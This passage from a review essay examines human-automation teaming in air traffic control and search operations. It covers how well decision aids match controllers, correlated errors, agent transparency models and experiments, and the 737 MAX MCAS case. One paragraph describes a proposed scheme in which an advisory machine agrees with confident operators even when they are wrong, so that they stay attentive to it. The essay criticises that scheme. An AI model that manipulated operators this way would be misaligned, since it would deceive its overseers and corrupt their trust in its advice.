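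The most useful findings concern how consistent controllers are. Of the 14 controllers, seven regularly steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four regularly steered it in front, and three did each twice. Whether a controller counted as consistent depended on what the researchers compared. A controller might always pass behind the other aircraft but vary which aircraft to turn, so a machine that had learned "turn aircraft A" would have missed what the controller does consistently. Westin and colleagues suggest that this could explain disagreements in earlier research, since controllers agree on how to solve conflicts when the description is abstract enough but disagree about specific instructions. Zacharias and colleagues did not resolve this same problem of choosing a level of abstraction.

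Asking controllers how they solve problems doesn't necessarily reveal what they do. Seven participants consistently had aircraft A go behind aircraft B, but in the questionnaire afterwards, none named that as their preferred solution, and four named the opposite. A machine built from their answers would have matched their stated preferences more closely than their actual solutions.

### MAHALO

MAHALO, a European project that ended in 2022, tried to go beyond replays to models of individual controllers, and examined whether an explanation could make up for a lack of resemblance. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report two simulations, one in Italy and one in Sweden. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the researchers analyzed data from 18 Italians and 14 Swedes after excluding two controllers with faulty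 data.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand (six scenarios, six times each). Some weeks later, they supervised software that handled the routine traffic and advised them on conflicts. The advice came from a model of that controller's own preferences, a group model, or an optimizer designed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of preferences. The display showed the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with the diagram and a sentence giving the target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in each of two conflicts, for 18 runs.

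The personal models were the weak part of the experiment. The researchers had meant to train a neural network for each controller. This had worked in an earlier study with 12 novices, especially for those who solved conflicts consistently, but in MAHALO each controller provided too little data for a network to learn reliably. They instead built each model from patterns in that controller's six solutions to the conflict in question. A few controllers had solved it the same way all six times, but most had varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn or the distance they left between the aircraft.

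The results differed from one conflict to the next.

| Simulation and conflict | Advice that controllers agreed with more | Advice they rated as more like their own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimized | Optimized |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimized | Personal and optimized |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Personal and group |

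(The similarity ratings for the last conflict differed across conditions, but the follow-up comparisons between particular kinds of advice were not significant.)

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project, says that personalization mattered "but not in a uniform direction". That is right if the models are compared by their labels, but controllers' ratings of the advice moved together with their ratings of how closely it resembled their own solutions. In Italy, the optimizer happened to suggest early, slight turns, and the controllers rated these as more like their own solutions than the advice from their supposedly personal models. The Italian result may therefore show only that the personal models represented the controllers poorly, and controllers may have favored whatever advice did resemble their own work.

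That reading is more favorable to congruence than the headline result, but the evidence for it is weak. Controllers gave both ratings at the same time, and a controller who likes a solution may well say she would have done the same. Participants in the 2015 study had rated identical solutions as more or less like their own depending on who supposedly proposed them.

A comparison based on behavior avoids this difficulty. The researchers split the controllers into two groups by whether the separation they had left between aircraft in the first session was close to the optimizer's target or far from it. When the display gave the full explanation in the second Italian conflict, a typical controller in the "closer" group left the advised separation unchanged, while a typical one in the "farther" group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Eleven differences between the groups were statistically significant,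 and in 10 of them the closer group responded more favorably. If the researchers compared the groups on all seven measures under every condition, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. The effect is therefore probably real, but groups of seven and nine people are too small to estimate its size.

The amount of explanation made no significant difference overall, and the trend was slightly negative. But explanation tended to widen the gap between the two groups. Controllers who already favored similar separations responded to the advice as well or better when it was explained, while those with different preferences tended to like it less once they could see its target separation. The pattern has exceptions, but it makes sense, because an operator can't object to a 10-mile target she doesn't know about.

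None of these studies can show whether congruence improves calibration. MUFASA's controllers chose between their own workable solutions and a colleague's, and the 2015 group knew that all the advice would work. There was no bad advice to catch, so a controller who rejected a suggestion in favor of another good solution made no mistake. The range of problems was also very narrow, with one measured conflict in 2015 and two in MAHALO. The tests do support the conclusions that people somewhat prefer solutions that resemble their own and that it is hard to find out what those solutions are.

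Personalized advice may also change the habits it is supposed to copy. CORDIS notes that MAHALO's advice always turned just one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. Such a controller has to understand a suggestion she would not have considered and compare it with her own plan, which may be more work than having no suggestion. Controllers also take over traffic from one another, so a machine tailored to the outgoing controller may leave a situation that the incoming one finds strange.

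### When the unfamiliar solution looks better

People don't always solve problems well, and a machine confined to their methods may miss better ones. In route planning, for example, some displays show controllers the region in which they can safely place a single turning point for an aircraft. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) notes that the restriction to one turning point makes such displays easy to understand but can make routes inefficient when several other aircraft are in the way. The paper proposes an algorithm that searches the same kind of safe and unsafe regions but can use several turning points. It found routes in an average of 3.69 milliseconds over a Dutch sector. The algorithm is congruent with controllers in how it represents the problem but not in how it solves it, since no controller searches thousands of candidate points. The researchers did not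 test with users whether controllers would find the routes any easier to understand.

But "better" means better by the measure the designers chose. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers expect standard flows, tidy headings and natural-looking maneuvers, and these preferences are very hard to write into a formula. Optimizers often produce paths that meet the mathematical criteria but look erratic to a controller. Odd maneuvers also create a practical problem, because the controller has to convey them to a pilot by radio in standard phrases.

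Project Bluebird, a collaboration between the British air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built one agent of each kind. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers derived from interviews with controllers, instructors' comments and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights, and improves the paths with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates variations and keeps the better ones. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested both agents on exercises from NATS's course for trainee controllers, and had instructors from NATS's training college grade the agents' performance.

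In January 2025 Hawk scored higher than Falcon on controlling technique because instructors recognized what it was doing, but it still failed. The final assessor rated Hawk unsatisfactory in all four areas tested, and Falcon in three. Falcon met the standard for delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height, which its developers had built in as a fixed constraint. By August the developers had revised Hawk's rules in response to the instructors' comments, and it passed everything except safety. The instructors could help correct Hawk's rules because they recognized them, a benefit of congruence that has little to do with trust.

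The comments on safety bear on the objection about better solutions. Falcon never let two aircraft come too close, and the instructors faulted it anyway. Controllers learn to *ensure* separation, which means issuing instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, a pilot responds late or the wind changes. A planner that trims those margins looks efficient until something unexpected happens. The instructors' discomfort with its solutions reflected a requirement missing from its objective. (Hawk fell short of the same standard, with six failures to ensure separation, so human-derived rules didn't guarantee it either.)

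*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which controllers thought aloud as they watched the two agents handle simulated traffic. For each aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that the agent considered relevant, and for Falcon it also drew the planned paths. The controllers found Hawk easier to interpret and could also say where it went wrong. When Hawk flagged a faster aircraft closing on a slower one, they objected that the difference was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", so the slower aircraft had never mattered. One controller said that Falcon showed what it intended to do with every flight, which was a lot to interpret.

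Hawk may have been easy to follow because of its human-derived rules or because it is much simpler than Falcon. Hawk plans only its next instruction, while Falcon plans the paths of many aircraft jointly. An equally simple agent with rules unlike a person's might have been just as easy to follow. Understanding an agent also did not guarantee that the controllers would trust it. One controller described growing more and more negative toward an agent that failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft and then repeated the mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn trust if its work falls below controllers' professional standards. The controllers were apparently judging the agents' competence, and they checked for it by looking for a familiar approach.

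### Shared blind spots

A second opinion is useful mainly when it differs from the first. Zacharias's slides describe the purpose of autonomy as extending and complementing human performance, and include a calculation of what a complementary machine could add. In this example, a person is right 90% of the time and a machine 85%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of cases. If the pair also chooses the right answer whenever only one of them has it, the pair is right 98.5% of the time, which the slide rounds to 98%.

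The slides recommend congruence a few pages earlier, but the calculation depends on the two not thinking too much alike. Let *h* and *m* be the error rates of the human and the machine, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = *hm* + ρ √[*h*(1 − *h*) *m*(1 − *m*)]

which for these figures is 0.015 + 0.107ρ. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, both are wrong 4.7% of the time and the pair can reach at most 95.3%. In the worst case the machine misses everything the human misses, plus some cases of its own. The pair then gets no further than the 90% the human managed alone.

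The other assumption, that people always settle on the right answer when they and the machine disagree, is just as doubtful. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with a machine switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. This table covers 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and its last row applies those rates to the slide's figures.

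| | Independent errors | Machine misses all that the human misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 850 |
| Only the human right | 135 | 50 |
| Only the machine right | 85 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 100 |
| Team correct if the right answer always wins | 985 | 900 |
| Team correct if people choose as Berger's participants did | 902 | 890 |

With realistic choices, almost the whole benefit of the independent machine disappears, and the like-minded machine does slight harm because its advice can only lead the operator to abandon a correct answer. Congruence could still help if following a like-minded machine's reasoning makes operators better at deciding who is right when the two disagree. It would not help enough in this extreme example, where even a perfect judge of the like-minded machine's advice gets 900 decisions right, two fewer than a poor judge of the independent machine's. It could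 help enough if the operator's and machine's errors overlapped less, but no experiment has measured whether congruence improves that judgment.

Shared errors also make agreement poor evidence that an answer is right. When the errors are independent, the operator and machine agree in 780 cases and are both wrong in 15 of them, so agreement cuts her chance of error from 10% to about 2%. The like-minded machine agrees with her in 950 cases, and both are wrong in 100 of those. Her chance of error after it agrees is 10.5%, slightly higher than before she asked, though she will probably feel more confident.

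How much a congruent machine's errors overlap with an expert's depends on what its designers copy. Experts make some mistakes because they follow a wrong rule and others because they are tired or distracted. A machine that follows an expert's rules will repeat the first kind of mistake, but it will avoid the second kind and can catch them for the expert. In their paper on the 14 Swedish controllers, Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformance will sometimes just reproduce human errors.

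Errors can overlap even if nobody sets out to copy anyone. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's and language models' predictions in forecasting and social science, and found that the errors were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. They also worked out why this matters so much for someone who doesn't know how good the machine is. If she knew exactly how the machine's predictions relate to the truth, she could benefit from any information it added to her own. If she doesn't, she needs a rule for using its advice that will help her, or at least do no harm, across all the possibilities she considers plausible. For numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, such a rule exists only if

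γ < δ × (the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the machine's, and δ is the smallest between the machine's estimates and the truth. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds for any machine that is at all informative. If they tend to go the same way, the machine must be more informative, or her own estimates noisier, for its advice to be sure to help. The more expert the operator, the less error covariance she can tolerate. If δ = 0.4, the limit is 0.1 for an operator whose estimates are 25% noise, but only 0.04 for one whose estimates are 10% noise.

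A machine can frame a problem as people do and still make errors independent of theirs, though, as one of the three cases in the Air Force volume shows. The aircraft relies on heat, and the operator relies on an orange shape in the video. Both use the same definition of the target and of what counts as finding it, so each can interpret the other's report, but a sun-warmed oil drum that fools the infrared detector need not look orange. Designers who want both advantages could have the machine represent the problem as people do but give it different evidence.

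In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose switching between two machines instead. In their model of human behavior, people ignore advice when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to the share of their confident judgments that the machine has agreed with. If a machine contradicts them in one out of five confident cases, they follow its advice in only 80% of the cases where they are unsure. The proposal therefore trains one machine to agree with people when they are confident and the other to be right when they are unsure, and software chooses which machine's advice to show. In tests that combined this behavioral model with data on real people's accuracy and confidence, the pair raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a single machine trained for its own accuracy.

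Under this scheme, the machine agrees with the operator when she is confident, even if she is wrong, to keep her attention. Over the Atlantic, it could confirm that a life raft is debris so that she will listen to it about the next contact. Its agreement is therefore no evidence that she is right, and she would have no way of knowing that.

Westin and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which a new aid starts out closely matched to each controller and gradually moves toward better solutions as trust grows. This might well make an unfamiliar tool easier to introduce. But the controller would have learned to trust the machine while it did what she would have done, and she would be relying on that trust after its behavior had changed. Her trust will be out of date unless someone tells her about the change and the machine is reliable enough in its new style to justify it.

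## What transparency means and what a transparent display shows

When a machine approaches a problem differently than its operator would, she has to rely on what it shows her about its reasoning. Researchers call a machine transparent when it shows enough about its reasoning, but they disagree about whether transparency is a property of the machine, its display or the operator's mind.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as the extent to which an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". An agent here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behavior, reliability and intentions. In *Transparent and Explainable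 Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a machine is transparent if it discloses the relevant information, regardless of how well the operator understands it.

A display written entirely in Dutch is transparent by Verhagen's definition even if the operator reads only English, because it discloses the information. By Bhaskara's definition, the operator must also understand the information, so the display becomes transparent only once she learns Dutch. A supervisor needs both disclosure and understanding, and a novice may not understand a display that an experienced rescue coordinator does.

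### Traces, explanations and predictions

Traceability concerns the record behind the display. An aircraft could log every step of every decision while the operator's screen stayed blank.

An explanation is an account that someone selects to answer a particular question. Verhagen distinguishes it from transparency by the information it adds. A rescue robot discloses a decision when it announces that it will search the kitchen, and it explains the decision when it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes the two mainly by time. Display transparency helps the operator follow the system as it acts, while explanation describes the logic behind its actions afterward. The committee expected that explanations in fast-moving work would mostly improve the operator's understanding for next time. The report also describes a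 more pessimistic view, that operators under pressure will be too busy to evaluate the machine in real time and will have to learn about it in briefings and debriefings.

These distinctions differ. If the screen shows the robot's reason as the robot heads for the kitchen, Verhagen would call that an explanation and Chen and colleagues would call it transparency. Two studies with "transparency" in their titles may therefore have tested different things.

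Observability is narrower than transparency, and means that the operator can see the machine's state, such as its position and fuel. Predictability means that she can tell what it will do next. An operator who has watched an aircraft turn toward every warm spot for a month can predict the next turn without knowing why it turns. An operator may also understand why an aircraft made one detour and still be unable to predict another.

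Builders of software agents use the word "transparency" just as loosely. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) studied early adopters who build systems from several language-model agents. Participants linked transparency to pictures of how the agents communicate, ways of evaluating their output, and tracing events to find out why something happened. One participant objected to the usual chat window because agents that talk to each other don't have to talk to the user in the same way.

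### The opposite meaning

In computer networking and remote control, "transparent" often means that the user doesn't notice the technology. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing-through" transparency. Human-factors researchers want the "seeing-into" kind, for which the paper suggests reviving an older word, "apparency".

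The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when designers choose the first kind. The aircraft's larger engines made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor reported too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that MCAS would work reliably in the background and left it out of the flight crew manual. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights. The pilots fought MCAS without a cockpit display of what it was doing, and both aircraft crashed.

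Skraaning and colleagues warn that showing the workings of every automatic function would almost certainly overload operators. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without showing the driver what it is doing, and it saves thousands of lives a year. A hidden function is acceptable if nobody will ever have to step in. With MCAS, a single bad sensor was enough to require the pilots to step in.

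### The three levels of the SAT model

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues developed at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known guide to what a display should show. Its levels describe the information about the agent that the interface should supply, and they are based on Endsley's three levels of an operator's situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). The model also draws on Lee's work on a machine's purpose, process and performance, and on a way of programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. It is intended to calibrate operators' trust rather than raise it.

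The search aircraft from the earlier example has left its lane to inspect a possible life raft. Suppose that it rejected the six-minute route because of a squall on its weather map, and that the map is 50 minutes old. Its display might then look like this:

| SAT level | What the operator gets | On the search aircraft's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and intended actions | Lane search suspended. Going to inspect contact by northern route, arriving in 9 minutes. |
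| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Contact rated 0.62 likely to be a life raft; threshold 0.5. Southern route (6 minutes) crosses squall; weather map 50 minutes old. |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Back in lane in 20 to 30 minutes, with enough fuel to finish it. Close-up image should identify the contact in about 8 cases out of 10. |

The first level shows the operator that the turn is deliberate and not caused by a gust or a navigation fault. She can use the second level to find the outdated map, and the third shows what she would lose by letting the aircraft continue.

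Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say that an operator may not need all of their levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. That is enough if she only has to allow or cancel the detour, but she couldn't discover that the longer route might be unnecessary, because the evidence for that is at level 2. People may need even less in very familiar tasks, where they can infer what an agent intends from its visible actions alone, according to *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025).

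Text like that in the table is often the slowest way to convey such information. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell for choosing among several vehicles. Each vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well equipped the vehicle is for the task. The operator can see at a glance why the software did not choose the closest one. Another of their designs shows the fuel supply as rows of blocks, which turn red if a plan would use up the reserve.

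Uncertainty is harder to show. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges or confidence limits instead of single probabilities. Evidence is mixed on whether people reason better with frequencies, such as "6 out of 10 contacts like this".

The 0.62 rating is also hard to place in the model. It is one of the aircraft's reasons for turning, which suggests level 2. But the model puts uncertainty at level 3 and ties it to predictions, and the rating is about what the object is now. The National Academies describe a scheme by Endsley and Jones that handles this better by allowing uncertainty at every stage. In the aircraft's case, the infrared data may be noisy, the software may have misread good data, a real raft may drift before the aircraft arrives, and the detour may be a poor choice even if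 none of that happens.

### Information in both directions

In the original model, information flows from the machine to the operator. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extended it to cover teamwork. The machine also shows its understanding of the person's job and which tasks the two share, and the person can correct its goals, reasoning or predictions. In their example, an agent plans around three constraints, and the operator knows from intelligence reports the agent hasn't seen that one of them is unimportant. The agent has to show her the constraints before she can tell it to ignore that one.

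For the search aircraft, the constraint could be the squall. If another crew has just reported clear skies, the operator tells the planner to ignore the old map, and it switches to the six-minute route. The aircraft might also show that judging the close-up image is her task, so that neither waits for the other to do it.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call the extended model dynamic because a change in one part affects the rest. A new plan changes which constraints matter and what the machine predicts, and a failed prediction makes it replan. In their example, a vehicle heading for a road sign gets stuck in a mud puddle, detects that it isn't at its predicted position, and adopts the new goal of getting out. If the display still showed the sign as the goal, the operator would misread what the vehicle did next.

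The extension stretches the word "transparency", because a machine might obey every instruction and reveal nothing about itself. A machine that accepts corrections is easier to direct, which is why the Defense Science Board listed redirection separately from observation.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already proposed that information should go both ways. He described four things that a person should know about a robot, each of which he calls a model:

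- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and the principles it follows, including when it might override a person.
- The task model covers what it is doing, how far it has got and how well it can do the job in these conditions. If a search robot hovers over one spot, that makes sense while it is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if it is supposed to be flying home.
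- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. If it locates emergency zones partly from ground sensors, an operator who hears that someone has compromised those sensors knows to steer it by hand.
- The environment model covers what it takes its surroundings to be. A robot that climbs to avoid hostile fire should let people know that its sensors work less well at that height.

Two more models concern the robot's information about the person. One covers the division of labor, and the other covers the person's state. Using a model of the operator's state, a robot might detect that she is overloaded and offer to take on more work, or take control if her fatigue becomes dangerous. Its estimate can be wrong, so an operator who is just concentrating would need a quick way to refuse the offer.

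Lyons's most useful departure from the SAT model is his suggestion that people learn the intentional and analytical models largely in training, which leaves the display free for information that changes from minute to minute. For example, an operator who already knows that oil drums can fool the raft detector needs only the contact's size and temperature to suspect one.

### How firm are the levels?

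*A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compares four of these models as guides to what a system should disclose, how and when. The report on the 737 MAX by Skraaning and colleagues, including Jamieson, is harsher about SAT. They write that SAT has weak conceptual foundations, is ambiguous in content and structure, and tries to cover too much. They found that different laboratory displays put different information at the same level, and that some put information that belonged to one level at another.

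The model's own papers support this. The 2014 report lists an agent's history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. The 2018 article describes a display for a robot that carries supplies for soldiers. The level 1 version of the display included the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, and the level 2 version added the top "motivator" behind the robot's actions, which sounds like much the same thing. If an experiment finds no difference between two such levels, that may be because the displays hardly differed.

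SAT is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a scale. "What, why and what next" are good questions for a designer to ask, but "level 2" doesn't identify a fixed amount or kind of information. Test results are also mixed. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

### Two displays that fail

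Suppose the search aircraft's display lists all 400 routes the planner considered, with each route's score and the age of its data. The stale weather map is in row 212. All the information is there, but an operator with a minute to decide will not find the one fact she needs. The National Academies borrow the term "soliloquies" for explanations like this, in which a system presents its entire reasoning to someone who wanted one part of it.

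Compressing the information doesn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that shows five kinds of evidence about risk and trustworthiness by varying its panels, colors and positions. There are too many combinations to remember, and two that look nearly identical can mean different things. A short summary with layers of detail beneath it is more promising, but the operator needs a reason to open the right layer.

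The opposite failure, leaving out the reason for a plan, is harder to notice. Suppose the display has three short lines, all true: the contact is rated 0.62, the aircraft has plenty of fuel, and there is a squall on the southern route. Flying around the squall would have added only a minute, which was not enough for the planner to reject the route. It rejected the route because the aircraft would have lost its radio link, but the designers gave the display no line for radio coverage. When the operator hears that the squall has passed, she tells the planner to ignore it and gets the same nine-minute route back. She may well conclude that the planner is broken.

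A designer can look for such gaps by asking which facts would have changed the decision if they had been different. Radio coverage or a rating below 0.5 would have changed it, but the squall or a little less fuel would not. This test can miss factors when two of them would each have ruled out the route, because changing only one leaves the decision the same. The display then has to show both factors. Both of these failed displays include level 2 information, so a designer who only checked that every level was present would have approved them.

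### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act bases its transparency standard on what people can do with the information. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions that describe their capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as running critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act exempts purely military systems and leaves unpiloted aircraft largely to aviation law.

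The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Feedback on status is roughly SAT's level 1, and this part of the directive does not require that operators see the system's reasons.

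IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard published in 2022, comes closest to treating transparency as dependent on the audience. Skraaning and colleagues, who described a draft of it, report that it sets separate measurable levels for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public. For users, the lower levels call for documentation and training material, and the higher levels call for a system that can explain on request what it has just done.

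## Experiments on showing operators more

Researchers usually test whether a fuller display helps by giving people the same machine with more or less information about its plans and reasons, making its advice wrong some of the time, and counting how often people follow that advice. In most experiments, students were in charge of simulated vehicles. A few used licensed reactor crews or military aviators.

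### Telling good plans from bad

IMPACT, a project funded by the US Department of Defense, developed software to help an operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) describes a laboratory version of this job, in which an agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants received four short messages per mission, two of them relevant, which gave them a chance to spot the bad plans.

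Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles it had picked, in a text box and a chart. The fullest also listed uncertainties in the agent's plan, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara's 2017 review gives the rates at which participants accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those rates. They are approximate because the calculation treats group averages as if they came from one person.

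| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

With more information, participants became much better at telling good plans from bad, while their tendency to accept plans changed little. At these rates, they would get about 68 decisions in 100 right with the plan alone, 80 with reasons added, and 86 with both reasons and uncertainty. Accepting every plan would give 62 or 63 right decisions. Reasons helped people judge both good and bad plans, while the statements of uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad ones. This result is better than that of the 131 students described earlier, who accepted more good advice when they could see the aid's reasoning but did not reject more bad advice.

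The reasons probably helped because they showed what the agent had taken into account. Suppose participants receive a message that the commander wants a thorough search, even if it is slow. A participant who sees only the plan has to work out whether the agent allowed for that. If the display also shows that the agent picked the plan for speed, she can see the mismatch at once.

The extra information didn't slow participants down or increase their workload. They rated the agent's suggestions as more trustworthy with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. They also rejected more of its wrong suggestions with the fullest display, so the higher ratings don't mean their trust was misplaced.

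*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with a redesigned display. Participants again performed better and calibrated their trust better when they saw more, without a significant increase in workload, but this time they took longer to respond. Bhaskara notes that in an early account of this work, the display with uncertainty information had the highest rate of correct acceptances but the lowest usability ratings, although that account gave no significance tests. If the pattern is real, a designer who relied on users' preferences would have chosen a worse display.

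Published descriptions differ on what participants in this experiment saw. According to the 2020 article, the simplest display showed only vehicle positions and proposed routes, and the others added reasons and then uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, even the simplest display included reasons, and the others added predictions and then uncertainty. Either way, the experiment supports showing operators more, but it isn't clear whether the reasons or the predictions produced the benefit.

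### Following a robot that gives no advice

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had sixty participants monitor the robot while looking out for threats. The robot made its own decisions without asking for approval, so participants had no advice to accept or reject. The researchers measured what participants knew about the robot by asking about its status, its reasons and what would happen next.

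Each participant used four displays. Adding the robot's predictions to its status and reasons helped people answer questions about its reasons and its future. Showing uncertainty as well made no further difference. Trust followed the same pattern, and workload did not differ between displays.

Participants were, unsurprisingly, better at reporting the robot's predictions when those predictions were on the screen. They also understood its reasons better, which is more interesting because the display without predictions had shown those reasons too. Seeing what the robot expected to happen may have helped participants understand why it acted as it did. The differences were modest, though, and the experiment can't show whether a participant with better answers would have stepped in at the right time.

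Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, likewise found in two studies that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. Uncertainty can still be worth showing, because in the IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the statements of uncertainty helped people most in rejecting bad plans.

The U.S. Army press release *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes later research in which people lost confidence in a robot after it made a mistake, even when it showed its reasoning. Calibrated trust requires some loss of confidence after a mistake, so this result is not necessarily a failure of transparency. It would be more worrying if a good explanation had kept people's confidence intact through every error.

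### Whether more reasoning brings complacency back

In this literature, complacency means relying on a machine without checking it enough. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) suspected that some insight into a machine's reasoning would reduce complacency and that too much would increase it again. They tested this with RoboLeader, a software agent that manages a team of robots.

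In their first experiment, 60 participants, most of them young adults, each led a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. They also watched camera feeds for hostile figures and answered questions from their command. (The researchers recruited 76 people but lost 16, including nine because of equipment faults and three because they fell asleep.) In each of three missions, RoboLeader suggested six detours around hazards on the map, two of which were wrong. To catch the wrong ones, participants had to use updates from command that arrived among messages meant for other units.

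The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog. The last group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

In a second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map now showed hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the current route, and RoboLeader's reasons now covered every hazard and the weight it had given each one. Here are the average numbers of mistakes per person in both experiments, with *d′* and *c* calculated from them.

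| Hazards on the map | RoboLeader's message | Wrong detours accepted (of 6) | Right detours rejected (of 12) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Detour only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.36 | −0.79 |
| Current route | Detour and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.21 | −0.23 |
| Current route | Detour, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.68 | −0.69 |
| Both routes | Detour only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
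| Both routes | Detour and reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| Both routes | Detour, reasons and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.32 | 0.01 |

In the first experiment, people given no reason accepted more than half of the wrong detours. A short reason cut this to about 20%, and adding the age of the report raised it to 44%. Both differences were statistically significant. Decision times and workload were about the same in all three groups.

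The trust ratings were a poor guide to how well operators caught wrong detours. On a scale from 12 to 84, the group that caught the most wrong detours trusted RoboLeader least, at 54.4. The group that saw the age of the report trusted it most, at 61.6, and accepted more than twice as many wrong detours as the first group.

Wright and colleagues think the age of the report caused trouble because it was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and participants who weren't sure what to make of it let RoboLeader decide. The search aircraft's display has the same weakness. "Weather map 50 minutes old" is useful to an operator who knows how fast squalls move in that area. Other operators would do better with a note that the squall may have left the southern route by now.

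But "complacency" may be too harsh a word here. The researchers had told participants that every proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route. As far as they knew, a needless detour would do little harm, so it was sensible to accept one when in doubt. The ages didn't confuse everyone, either. Of the 12 participants who got all 18 decisions right, six had seen the ages.

In the second experiment, the three messages made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. Participants could see the hazards on both routes, so RoboLeader's reasons added little to what they knew. This time the group that saw the age accepted the most wrong detours, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

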